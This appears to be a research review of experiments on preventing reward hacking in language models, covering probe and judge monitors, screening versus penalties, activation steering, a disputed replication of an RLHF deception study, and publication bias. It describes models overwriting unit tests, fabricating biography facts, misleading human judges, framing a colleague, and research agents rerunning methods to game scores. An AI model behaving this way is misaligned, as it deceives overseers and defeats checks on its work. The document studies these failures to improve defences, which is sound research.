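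Half of these studies used four runs or fewer. That may be enough when results vary little between runs, but not when each run either fails completely or stays clean. A team would need 29 clean runs to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 10%. Cost is an obstacle. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* lists $7,909 in computing costs for the original benchmark.

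Comparisons between fixes need even more runs. The probe penalty failed in none of its three runs and the simulated 90% monitor failed in one of three. If the two were equally good, a single failure would still fall in the simulated monitor's group half the time. There is slightly stronger evidence that penalties prevent hacking better than screening. Hacking rose above 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs. If those five failures had fallen at random, at least four would have been in the screening group about 16% of the time.

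### What changed in the conference papers

Wong, Engels and Nanda developed the benchmark into papers for ICLR and ICML in 2026. The conference pages do not show whether either paper was in the main track or a workshop, where review is often lighter, so the conference names alone are weak evidence of how closely reviewers checked the results.

| Version | Environments | Inoculation prompting | Main claim of success |
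|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 post | One | Tested | Perfect monitors prevent hacking and match or beat training without the loophole |
| ICLR abstract, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* | Two | Tested | The best fixes perform comparably to training without the loophole, with no significant rise in hacking |
| ICML abstract, Wong and colleagues | Three | Not mentioned | Hacking falls "from 70-100% to 0%" in the two newer environments |
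| November 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues | Three | Mentioned only as earlier work | Some fixes reduce hacking to its level before training |

The November paper uses ten runs per setting and 400 training steps in the coding environment. All the untreated runs on the standard problems still hacked, but now most runs with a basic probe or judge penalty did too. The models trained with the judge ended only slightly better at coding than before training, and those trained with the probe ended slightly worse.

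This does not directly contradict the original probe result. In 2025, Wong trained the probe on the same kind of hacks it would later have to detect, whereas the basic probe in the November paper learned from examples of deception and similar behaviour on unrelated tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from their own environment, it suppressed hacking much better. A developer who already has examples of a hack can expect more from a probe than a developer looking for an unknown hack.

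The November paper makes the simulated monitors a more useful control by adding one with 50% accuracy, which flags answers at random. Simulated monitors with higher accuracy prevented more hacking, so random punishment alone does not explain their effect. The 70% and 90% versions also did at least as well as the basic probe and judge, even when the real monitors had equal or higher accuracy before training. In 2025, the probe had appeared to do better than the 90% simulation.

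The result for perfect screening changed most. All three runs had seemed clean in 2025, although hacking rose slowly in some of them. In the November paper, four of ten runs hacked. If the true failure rate were 40%, three runs would still all be clean 22% of the time. The longer training may also have given hacks more time to spread. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) describe hacking that rebounds during training in a similar coding environment, which is another reason not to judge a fix from a short run.

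A perfect monitor can fail in this way because the experiment counts an answer as a hack only if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones. Screening leaves in correct answers that also overwrite the tests, as well as failed attempts to overwrite them. The model can therefore keep practising the overwriting and later use it to pass with wrong answers. A penalty at least discourages the full hack. The 2025 post had already reported that attempted hacks grew under screening, but the count of four failures in ten runs appears in an appendix to the November paper, where readers could easily miss it.

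Wong and colleagues now recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe, because training against a monitor can erode its accuracy. They also recommend easier training problems. Without any fix, hacking appeared in only 60% of runs on an easier set, compared with 100% on the standard set, and doubling the length of training on the easier problems made little difference. However, because 40% of runs on the easier set show no hacking even without a fix, a useless fix tested there in three runs would show no hacking in any of them about 6% of the time.

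The November paper leaves out two earlier findings. It does not test inoculation prompting, and its text does not discuss whether training with a perfect monitor still leads to better coding than training without the loophole.

### Hacks outside coding

The two newer environments let researchers check whether the recommendations work for other kinds of hack. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions. Half the prompts suggest a wrong diagnosis, and the model gets partial credit for agreeing with it. In the other, the model writes short biographies under a reward that gives extra weight to detail, and it learns to fill them with invented facts.

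Wong and colleagues improved the fixes by flagging answers more readily and using easier problems, along with either screening or a more capable judge. In the medical environment, the improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without lowering performance. The improved probe reduced hacking by 22.4 points but lowered performance by 1.2 points.

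On separate test examples, the medical probe flagged 75% of hacks but also 48% of the other answers. Screening with it discards a large share of honest work, so some of the benefit could come from learning from fewer answers. A random control could settle this, but the team ran one only in the coding environment.

In the biography environment, a biography counted as a hack if it made at least 11 claims and the Wikipedia text used for checking supported fewer than 20% of them. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9, and screening made the probe's result slightly worse. A model can stop hacking under this definition and still invent many facts. Models trained with the improved judge had support for 32% of their claims, compared with 11% for untreated models and 49% for models trained with the balanced reward.

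These results fit the cautious wording of the November abstract better than the ICML claim of a fall to 0%. The measures may differ, since the ICML figure could be the share of runs that hacked, whereas the later results for these environments are average hacking rates. Wong and colleagues conclude that "no intervention method fully mitigated reward hacking without impacting performance". Their improved medical judge came close to doing so, but it reduced hacking to the level seen without the loophole, which was above zero.

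### Steering a model while it works

A monitor can also be used after training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B while it worked on coding tasks, without retraining it. They found a direction associated with hacking by comparing the model's activity in passages where it decided to hack with its activity in passages where it declined to.

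In the capping method used by Meek and colleagues, p measures how far the current activity points in the hacking direction, and τ is a limit. When p exceeds τ, the method subtracts the difference. With τ = 2, it subtracts 3 if p = 5 and nothing if p = 1. A simpler method, addition, shifts the activity by the same amount at every step. Meek and colleagues also found directions by optimizing for a shift that made the model more likely to choose an honest submission over a hack.

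The experiments tested the methods on 30 programming tasks with corrupted tests, which a model could pass only by hacking, and on the original versions of those tasks. There were two attempts at each task.

| Treatment | Hacked the corrupted tasks | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| A prompt with rules against hacking | 2% | 77% |
| Optimized direction, strength 12 | 0% | 77% |
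| Optimized direction, strength 16 | 0% | 82% |
| Optimized direction, strength 20 | 0% | 72% |

The best setting appears to eliminate hacking and improve coding, but the coding improvement is probably noise, because the setting tied for the highest solve rate among 20 steering settings, and slightly weaker and stronger versions solved fewer tasks. Readers can easily see this because Meek and colleagues report all the settings.

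The advantage over the prompt is also tiny. With 60 attempts per setting, the difference between 2% and 0% is one attempt. Meek and colleagues argue that steering should be more robust, because a user's instruction to ignore rules against hacking undid most of the prompt's benefit. But they did not test the steered models with that instruction, so they lack the comparison that would support their argument.

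They also tried steering on tasks outside coding, where the untreated model hacked in 42% of answers. The strongest setting reduced this to 6%, but unusable answers rose from 4% to 11%. A milder setting gave 12% hacking and 6% unusable answers. The two seeds in the coding test varied only the answers of one fixed model, so the test didn't measure how steering would work on models from other training runs.

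### Grading penalties, screening and steering

The evidence supports penalties within limits. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. But a program could detect every hack in those puzzles, so this result supports penalties with a reliable monitor. Wong and colleagues' ten-run tests show how much weaker the protection can be with a basic probe or judge. Beigi, Jin and colleagues' (2026) auditing classifier is also a monitor, but the evidence for it comes from their own paper.

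No independent team has tested screening. Wong knew of no earlier work that had used it against reward hacking, and the evidence here comes from the same team. That team's later results are a reason for caution, because even a perfect monitor failed in four of ten runs.

No one has independently tested the steering methods either. Meek and colleagues' results support the claim that steering greatly reduces hacking in one model on a small set of tasks, but not that it works better than a well-written prompt.

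## When the reward hacking itself does not reproduce

Researchers can test a fix only where a model hacks without it. Most tests therefore rely on a demonstration, meaning an environment or training set-up in which someone has already seen hacking. If that hacking came from a programming error, or appears only in some models, developers learn less from the test than it seems. One of the most detailed checks of a demonstration concerns a paper from ICLR 2025.

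### Persuasive answers about long stories

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether models learn to convince people of wrong answers through ordinary RLHF, using "standard, innocuous practices". In most earlier demonstrations, researchers had prompted, trained or rewarded models in ways designed to make them mislead.

Wen and colleagues' main task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained Llama-2-7B on this task with PPO in two experiments. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In a third experiment, they rewarded a coding model for passing the two easiest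 tests for each programming problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 judges had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each. Correctness barely improved in any experiment, but approval rose:

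| Experiment | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

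Wen and colleagues also tested a probe as a possible fix. Earlier researchers had used one to detect flawed code from a deliberately corrupted model, with a score of 99.3% where chance is 50%. A similar probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. They concluded that a detector that works on planted misbehaviour may miss misbehaviour that arises naturally. This assumes that the hacking in their experiments did arise naturally.

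### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question that assumption in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their work began at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as an attempt to extend the experiment with AI judges. They ran the original code with the general reward model and saw the same pattern, in which the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting checkpoint supplied with the code already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which the original authors had not known.

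Looking for the cause, they found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can read 4,096. They asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories as lacking it. GPT-4o answered 5–8% of the questions wrongly even with the full story, but these figures suggest that answering honestly could raise accuracy only slightly. A model that correctly answered the 13.6% of validation questions with enough information and guessed on the rest would score 13.6 + 86.4/2, or 56.8%, compared with about 52% for the original starting model.

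The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both scored arguments without access to any of the story, so they could not check quotations against it. The people whose judgments had trained the task-specific model had not read the whole story either, but they had other aids, such as a tool that verified quotations. In most cases, then, the policy could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to raise the reward.

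Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix table lists the inputs to the reward model and the policy, and the story appears in neither list. Because the policy was in fact given part of the story, readers could not have learned from the table that the reward model received none of it.

### What the rerun settled

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also asked the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, proxy reward and accuracy rose together.

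To isolate the effect of the full story, they kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that received no story.

| Set-up | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Llama 2, shortened stories | About 52% | About 50% |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, full stories | 49% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, shortened stories | Not stated | Close to chance |

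The full story clearly accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but it does not explain why the hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues also saw no hacking in the last set-up, where both faults were back. The newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, but the team did not test these separately. In their summary, they still attribute the original hacking "entirely" to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than their ablation supports.

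The result also depends on the definition of hacking. Chandna and colleagues looked for a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues require only that the proxy reward improves significantly while the true reward does not, so a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance would still count as hacking. The original drop in accuracy was only about two points, and with so few runs, its absence from a later run could be random variation.

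The rerun covered one of the three experiments and used no human judges. In the programming experiment, Chandna and colleagues found that the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense programs that people struggle to check. But they did not retrain the coding model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reading results are therefore in more doubt than the programming result, which also showed the largest rise in approval.

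As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the training code worked and that the proxy caused the problem. The control does not show whether the proxy failed because it shared ordinary human weaknesses or because it was not given the story.

### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues posted their findings on 1 December 2025 with a reply from the original authors, who call their experiment a model organism. In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers build to exhibit a problem so they can study it. The original authors say they designed the flaws in the reward but did not prompt, fine-tune or reward the model to deceive people, so the deception was unintended.

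They also defend the setup as realistic, because popular training software often truncates text and many companies may lack the computing power to train on long documents. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. They accept that intention is a matter of degree but stand by their claim.

Their argument about intention is reasonable, since hardly any reward hacking would be unintended if every flawed reward made the resulting behaviour intentional. Their argument about realism is weaker. The human judges in their study had the passage and could look up a quotation, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Limited supervision also doesn't explain why the policy had access to so little of the story. The policy often lacked the information it needed to answer, whereas the usual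 worry about RLHF is that a well-informed model will mislead a poorly informed judge.

Describing the experiment as a model organism also fits poorly with the original paper, which presents its pipeline as standard and contrasts it with work that induces misbehaviour on purpose. Readers had no reason to expect the model was answering questions about stories it had mostly not seen.

People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and the rerun by Chandna and colleagues does not change that. They also agree that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but argue that we can learn little from these experiments about how often standard RLHF would produce such a model.

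The probe's failure is also harder to interpret, because the internal activity of a model that is guessing may contain no sign that its answer is false. The probe could fail on such a model and still work on one that does represent its answer as false. A faulty demonstration can therefore make a fix look better or worse than it is.

### A year from first contact to publication

Chandna and colleagues first sent results to the original paper's first author in late 2024 and sent more in June 2025. They published about a year after that first contact, when the ICLR conference where the original paper appeared was already over. They blame part of the delay on a tight academic computing budget. Each run with full stories needed about eight A100 graphics processors for three days, or 576 processor-hours. They could do only one run at a time and usually waited several days for machine access.

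These constraints also help explain why they never tested the new model and the new prompts separately. They could have waited for a more complete study or dropped the project, especially as they had not set out to check the paper. Instead they published what they had and said that the evidence was incomplete. A later version appeared in ICLR's 2026 blogpost track, but it leaves out the reply in which the original authors defended their work.

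### Models that would not learn to hack

Other researchers have struggled to produce hacking in the first place. The non-profit research group EleutherAI built an environment to compare monitors and fixes, which it describes in *Investigating reward hacking*. The environment had about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem came with a flawed checker and a secure one, so the team could look for programs that passed the first and failed the second. The problem descriptions contained hints about the flaw.

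EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, and the team considered such prompting too unlike ordinary training. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that contained bugs but were accepted by the weaker checker.

The team then used supervised fine-tuning, training models on 371 examples of 13 exploits and testing them on 13 other exploits. When asked to find hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A fix tested on Qwen with ordinary prompts would therefore have had almost no hacking to remove.

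However, Qwen models can learn to hack without being asked, as Wong's Qwen3-4B did. Reinforcement learning can only reward a hack that the model tries, so the results may differ because the models came across working hacks at different rates. Before training, Wong's model tried the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per step, that is about one attempt every four steps, and the loophole was open in every problem. If it had been open in only one problem in 26, the model would have tried it on a problem where it worked about once every 113 steps, or fewer than twice in Wong's 200-step runs. This is only an illustration, because EleutherAI's exploits varied in difficulty.

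When a model does not reproduce the reward hacking, researchers can tell it about the hacks. Golechha, Black and Bloom did this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, where they tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with open models. They either described the hacks in the prompt or first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used similar methods on four other models.

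| Experiment | How models learned about the hacks | Learned to hack | Did not, or only very slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong | By finding the loophole during training | Qwen3-4B | |
| EleutherAI | Hints in the problems | | Qwen 3 8B and 14B |
| Golechha and colleagues | Descriptions in the prompt | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | |
| Golechha and colleagues | Synthetic documents | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
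| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* | Prompt or synthetic documents | Two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | |

No model family is consistently the most prone to hacking. GPT-OSS hacked more readily than Qwen after EleutherAI's fine-tuning, but it did not learn to hack from Golechha and colleagues' documents, while Olmo did. To get consistent results, Golechha and colleagues also had to switch to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, and change the training settings to encourage exploration in the runs that used documents.

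The wider misconduct that Anthropic reported was less consistent than the hacking. After the document training, two runs of Olmo 3 7B that differed only in seed framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. In the experiments with descriptions in the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B became hardly more misaligned than a model trained without the hacks. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop misconduct from spreading, so it can't show much benefit in a model where misconduct hardly spreads. This may help explain why Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it.

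In a 2026 follow-up on early signs of hacking, EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The team had had persistent software problems with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning allowed many more experiments with more predictable results. Most exploits early in training seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. A monitor that looks for stated intentions could miss many of these early hacks.

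EleutherAI later released *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a Qwen model that had learned about the exploits from synthetic documents. This gives other teams a shared starting point for studying hacking under reinforcement learning. But a fix that works on hacks a model learned from documents might not work on hacks it discovers itself.

### Running Wong's code

Wong made the code for the Leetcode environment public, and people who have run it report different results. One reader commented on the original post that a run without a fix produced almost no hacking. Wong asked for the files from the run, and the public exchange ends without an explanation. The cause could be a difference in data, since the filtered datasets were missing from the code repository until an update, or it could be an incorrect setting.

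Another commenter wrote that the environment "replicates" and posted a plot as proof, but to save time they had spent the first 70 steps mixing in answers from a model that already hacked. Wong's models took about 80 to 100 steps to find the loophole without that help, so the plot is not evidence that hacking emerges unaided. On Manifund, Michael Clark also writes that the code replicates, but he gives no figures. The two endorsements may come from the same person.

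These reports are much weaker evidence than the later runs by Wong and colleagues, in which all ten untreated models hacked on the standard problems. Even that result is compatible with up to 26% of runs showing no hacking, so a single run without hacking would not contradict it. A full set of untreated runs by another team is still missing. Each of Wong's original runs took about three hours on four H200 processors, or 12 processor-hours. Ten would take about 120 processor-hours, roughly a fifth of what Chandna and colleagues needed for one run on a slower chip.

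### Fixes for problems that developers may not have

Suppose a team had used Wen and colleagues' reading task to test a fix that makes the model reason before it answers. Chandna and colleagues' ablation suggests that the fix might have appeared to work, because the fall in accuracy disappeared when they changed the model and the prompts. The team could have truthfully reported less hacking without noticing that the model still didn't have access to most of the story. That result would have been of little use to a developer whose model did have access to it.

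Two checks would make this mistake less likely. Researchers can estimate the best score an honest model could achieve. In the reading task, this would have been about 57%, which would have exposed the problem before any training. They can also report how many untreated runs hacked, preferably for several model families.

Untreated runs are harder to report when the model doesn't hack in any of them, because the team has no problem to fix and usually no paper to write. EleutherAI published its difficulties with Qwen before moving to GPT-OSS. If other teams switch models without reporting the first attempt, the published record will contain only the combinations of model and environment that produce hacking.

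Leaving out environments where models don't hack can make a fix look more useful than it is, even if every published result is correct. Suppose researchers build ten environments, and untreated models hack in 80% of answers in three of them and never in the other seven. If only those three are published, a fix that halves hacking would show a reduction of 40 percentage points, but the average reduction across all ten would be only 12 points. If the fix also made models worse at coding, they could be worse in all ten.

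## Where failed fixes are reported and what keeps them unpublished

Researchers who find that a fix fails rarely write a paper about it. The result is more likely to appear in a forum post, a workshop, an appendix or a report about something else, where someone searching for work on reward hacking can easily miss it.

### Forum posts, workshops, appendices and engineering reports

Forum posts are quick to write and don't need a reviewer's approval. The finding that steering vectors could drive gradient routing only in a toy setting appeared on LessWrong. Wong's lukewarm result for inoculation prompting came out in a post in December 2025, and the November 2026 paper does not include it.

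A few workshops invite negative results. Karl and colleagues point to one at NeurIPS called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", whose 2023 edition covered failures of foundation models, and to another for language research. Papers also often use their appendices to report failures of methods they otherwise recommend. Wong and colleagues, for example, report there that their perfect screening failed in four of ten runs.

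Engineering reports are harder to use because they describe fixes as steps towards a working product. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, rewarding correctness and speed. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. They suggest that a weak model writes hardly any correct programs, so the copies are the only answers that earn a reward. They switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which found a subtler shortcut by rewriting the simple operations and leaving the slow ones to the standard library. They then gave zero reward to any answer that still used the library's functions.

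Both changes may have worked, but the discussion of reward hacking gives no hacking rates before or after either. A developer who can only run a small model would want to know whether the stricter check is enough on its own. The same report mentions other failures in passing. Rewarding programs just for compiling or running led the model to write programs that compiled but were wrong. A KL penalty, added to keep the model from lapsing into nonsense, slowed learning and did not make training more stable. Baronio and colleagues had too little computing power for more thorough ablations.

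### Ideas without results

Checking which proposed fixes have been tested gives a rough idea of how much is missing. The table lists ten fixes that AI safety researchers discussed informally in 2025, along with any tests of them in the studies covered here.

| Proposed fix | Published test |
|---|---|
| Ask for the hack during training, then drop the request | Several, with mixed results |
| Tell the finished model not to hack | Meek and colleagues: hacking fell from 27% to 2% |
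| Confine hacking to one part of the network and switch it off | Worked only in a toy setting |
| Use a probe to catch hacks | Wong and colleagues: results depended on the probe |
| Forbid hacking while the model answers, then train without that instruction | Only a related method, which failed at Anthropic |
| Train a fresh model on a hacking model's honest answers | Only a related method, Khalifa and colleagues' filtering |
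| Save the most robust environments for the end of training | None |
| Train the model to correct a flagged hack, leaving its first attempt alone | None |
| Have the model write one answer for the reward and another for the user | None |
| Limit how much the model explores | None |

Four of the ten ideas have a direct test and four have none. Where a test is missing, it could be that nobody tried the idea, that somebody tried it and gave up, or that a test exists under another name. To tell which, one would need a record of attempts, like the list of funded experiments that Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits started from. Some ideas are easier to test than others, which probably explains part of the pattern, since two of the tested ideas need little more than a change of prompt.

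### What companies disclose about their own fixes

AI companies do report some failures. Anthropic described a version of inoculation prompting that was less effective than the one that worked, and has named models it trained with the method in its risk reports. OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its evaluations had missed. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new evaluations, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. Adding several safeguards together was a sensible response to an incident, but nobody can credit an improvement to any one of them without further tests.

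Open models help only partly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that anyone can download, and its outside evaluations include a reward hacking benchmark from the company Gray Swan. The abstract gives refusal rates for harmful requests but no figure for reward hacking. A benchmark measures the finished model, so somebody would have to repeat the training without a particular safeguard to learn what it contributed. Beam's reinforcement learning took four weeks on 10,500 processors, or up to about 7 million processor-hours, compared with 12 processor-hours for one of Wong's runs.

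Outsiders also can't check how many versions of a fix a company tried before the one it describes, or whether the fix would work in the company's private training environments. Short summaries can also drop important qualifications. Anthropic's list of research posts sums up an inoculation experiment as "This model does not learn to hack." Wichers and colleagues found less hacking, and the size of the reduction depended on the prompt.

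### Why a failed fix is hard to publish

Karl and colleagues argue that researchers have little reason to re-implement and compare existing methods when a new method is much more likely to be accepted. Reviewers are supposed to judge significance and originality, but a higher score is easier to recognise. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) add in *HARK Side of Deep Learning* that authors' reluctance to publish is hard to separate from the preferences of journals and conferences, because authors may hold back what they expect editors to reject. Even authors reporting a success may leave out failures that they fear would make it look less impressive.

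The cost of repeated runs can also keep failed fixes unpublished. Computing for Wong's original benchmark cost $7,909, according to Manifund, of which $7,025 went to renting graphics processors and $884 to the Claude judge. Running ten seeds per setting instead of three would have cost about $26,000 if the whole bill rose in proportion. A team whose fix fails in its first run has little reason to pay for nine more, and reviewers can reasonably reject a paper with so little evidence.

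It is also easy to blame a failure on poor tuning. A team can stop and write up a good result, but after a bad one it can always try another learning rate or a stronger penalty. When the money runs out, the team still can't rule out that the next setting would have worked, so its members may sincerely believe they have nothing to report.

### The case for leaving some failures unpublished

A badly run experiment that finds nothing can also mislead people. Lee wants more failures published, but warns that a large number of careless, uncurated reports could be worse than the current lack of them.

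The fifty imaginary fixes show how this could happen. With 80% power, two of the ten good fixes look like failures. If hurried teams tune the fixes poorly and power falls to 30%, seven of the ten do. Publishing everything would then record negative results for most of the fixes that work. Karl and colleagues see a benefit in other researchers avoiding ideas known to fail. But if a reported failure is wrong, researchers would be avoiding a good idea, and perhaps nobody would correct the mistake.

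Karl and colleagues reply that tuning and coding errors distort positive results too, and that reviewers should reject a badly run experiment whatever its result. That is fair but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a carefully measured success shows that at least one setting works, while a failure shows only that the settings the team tried didn't.

A better answer is to state failures narrowly. "This penalty did not reduce hacking in Qwen3-4B at three strengths, with five runs each" is useful and hard to misread, and if the code is public, another team can check the tuning. Lee also suggests sorting failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which it was, but has not tested whether people would apply these labels consistently. Many failed reward hacking fixes would probably be unclear cases, since few teams can afford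 enough runs to identify the cause. Short reports with code, settings and the number of runs still seem better than publishing nothing, as long as readers don't treat each one as a full independent test.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

In 2019, Gencoglu and colleagues proposed results-blind review for machine learning, in which reviewers would accept a paper before its results exist, as with Registered Reports. In Karl and colleagues' version, reviewers don't see the results in the first round but do see them before the final decision, so some of the pressure for positive results would remain.

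The best evidence for guaranteed publication comes from psychology, where Registered Reports contain far fewer positive results than standard papers. Researchers chose the format themselves, however, which may explain part of the difference. In machine learning, guaranteed publication is still a proposal, and Gencoglu and colleagues concede that good reviewers are scarce. The format would suit an independent test of a finished fix better than the development of a new one, because developers need to change their method as they go.

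Workshops and other venues for negative results have a mixed record. Karl and colleagues note that an online journal for negative results in language research and machine learning had seen little recent activity, and that nobody followed up a 2011 special issue on unexpected results. The surviving workshops show that some researchers will submit failures when invited. It is unknown whether this changes what they send to the main conferences.

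In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) welcome the Reproducibility Track that NeurIPS introduced in 2026, which could publish refutations. The track grew out of a yearly challenge to reproduce published papers and is too new to have had a measurable effect. López-Moreno and colleagues worry that readers of the original paper will never see the track's reports and that a conference can accept only a limited number.

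They propose letting any researcher submit a check of a published paper to the journal or proceedings where it appeared. Reviewers would assess the report without rerunning the code. If the results held up, the paper would receive a badge, with separate badges for checks that use the authors' code and those that use newly written code. If the results did not hold up, the original authors could respond, and the journal would link a confirmed negative report to the paper.

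Evidence for such schemes is modest. When NeurIPS encouraged authors to release code in 2019, many more did. Papers with badges, which authors usually request themselves, have better long-term availability of code and data but generally don't get more attention. Neither finding shows that readers discover more failures. Independent websites can also shut down. Papers with Code, which linked papers to other people's implementations, closed in 2025, and many of the links were permanently lost.

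Rerunning code can also confirm a bad result. López-Moreno and colleagues cite an audit of 18 recommendation algorithms from leading conferences. Only seven were reproducible, and simple methods could beat six of those. Chandna and colleagues saw the published pattern when they ran the original code and discovered the shortened stories only afterward, so a check that only compared the numbers might have given that experiment a badge.

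### Research by AI systems

AI systems have begun to invent and test fixes themselves, and they learn about earlier research from the published record. Lee argues that a model trained mostly on positive results will overestimate how often experiments succeed. Lee proposes testing this by having models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but did not run the test.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to quantify the risk with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. Chauhan then assumes that an AI system multiplies the distortion by 1.4 when it searches the literature, 1.3 when it summarizes what it found and 1.2 when it grades its own ideas, or about 2.2 in total. These multipliers are rough and drawn from related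 studies. Applying them to psychology's gap gives 1.22, which is above the maximum of 1 for a difference between two shares. Chauhan calls the result an index, and it is best read as an argument about the direction of the bias.

There is better evidence on what automated researchers do with their failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten problems, including reward hacking, in a small open model. Before each experiment, an agent described its method in a short paper without results and the system froze the text, so each attempt was in effect preregistered. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it and posted the outcome for the whole team.

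The agents followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. On two other problems, they changed approach when an alternative scored better. Sharing results may also have helped. In one comparison on sycophancy, a team closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when its agents could read one another's results and 17.1% when they could not. Each condition was run only once, so this is weak evidence, and the shared results included successes as well as failures.

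Chen and colleagues report failed attempts more fully than most researchers do. An earlier version of their paper plots the score of every method, including those rejected for damaging other skills. The plot includes 44 attempts to fix reward hacking. It shows how often the agents failed but not what they tried, and the main text describes the methods mostly in aggregate.

The study also tested 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers and reports all of their scores. On three of the seven problems these ideas addressed, none scored above zero while keeping the model's other skills. The researchers could not revise their ideas, so this is a harsh estimate of how often experts' proposals work.

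Keeping a full record also exposed selective reporting. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those 39 an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three for its problem. A human team could do the same without leaving any record of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this bias in their own results, because the best of roughly 150 noisy scores will usually be too high.

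The winning method for reward hacking closed 96% of the gap. The tests measured whether a small model exploits a proxy when given the chance, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The method also lowered the model's GSM8K score by 10 points, but it still passed the check on general skills, because a method fails that check only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training do not overlap.

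That rule is lenient. Suppose a model's score on the 200 test problems falls from 60% to 50%. The intervals, about 53% to 67% and 43% to 57%, overlap, so the method passes, although a standard test of the difference would find a significant drop (p ≈ 0.04). Chen and colleagues state in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that skills are unchanged. Anthropic's announcement says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper's first abstract claimed that the methods preserved general capability, and a later version says that they "largely" did.

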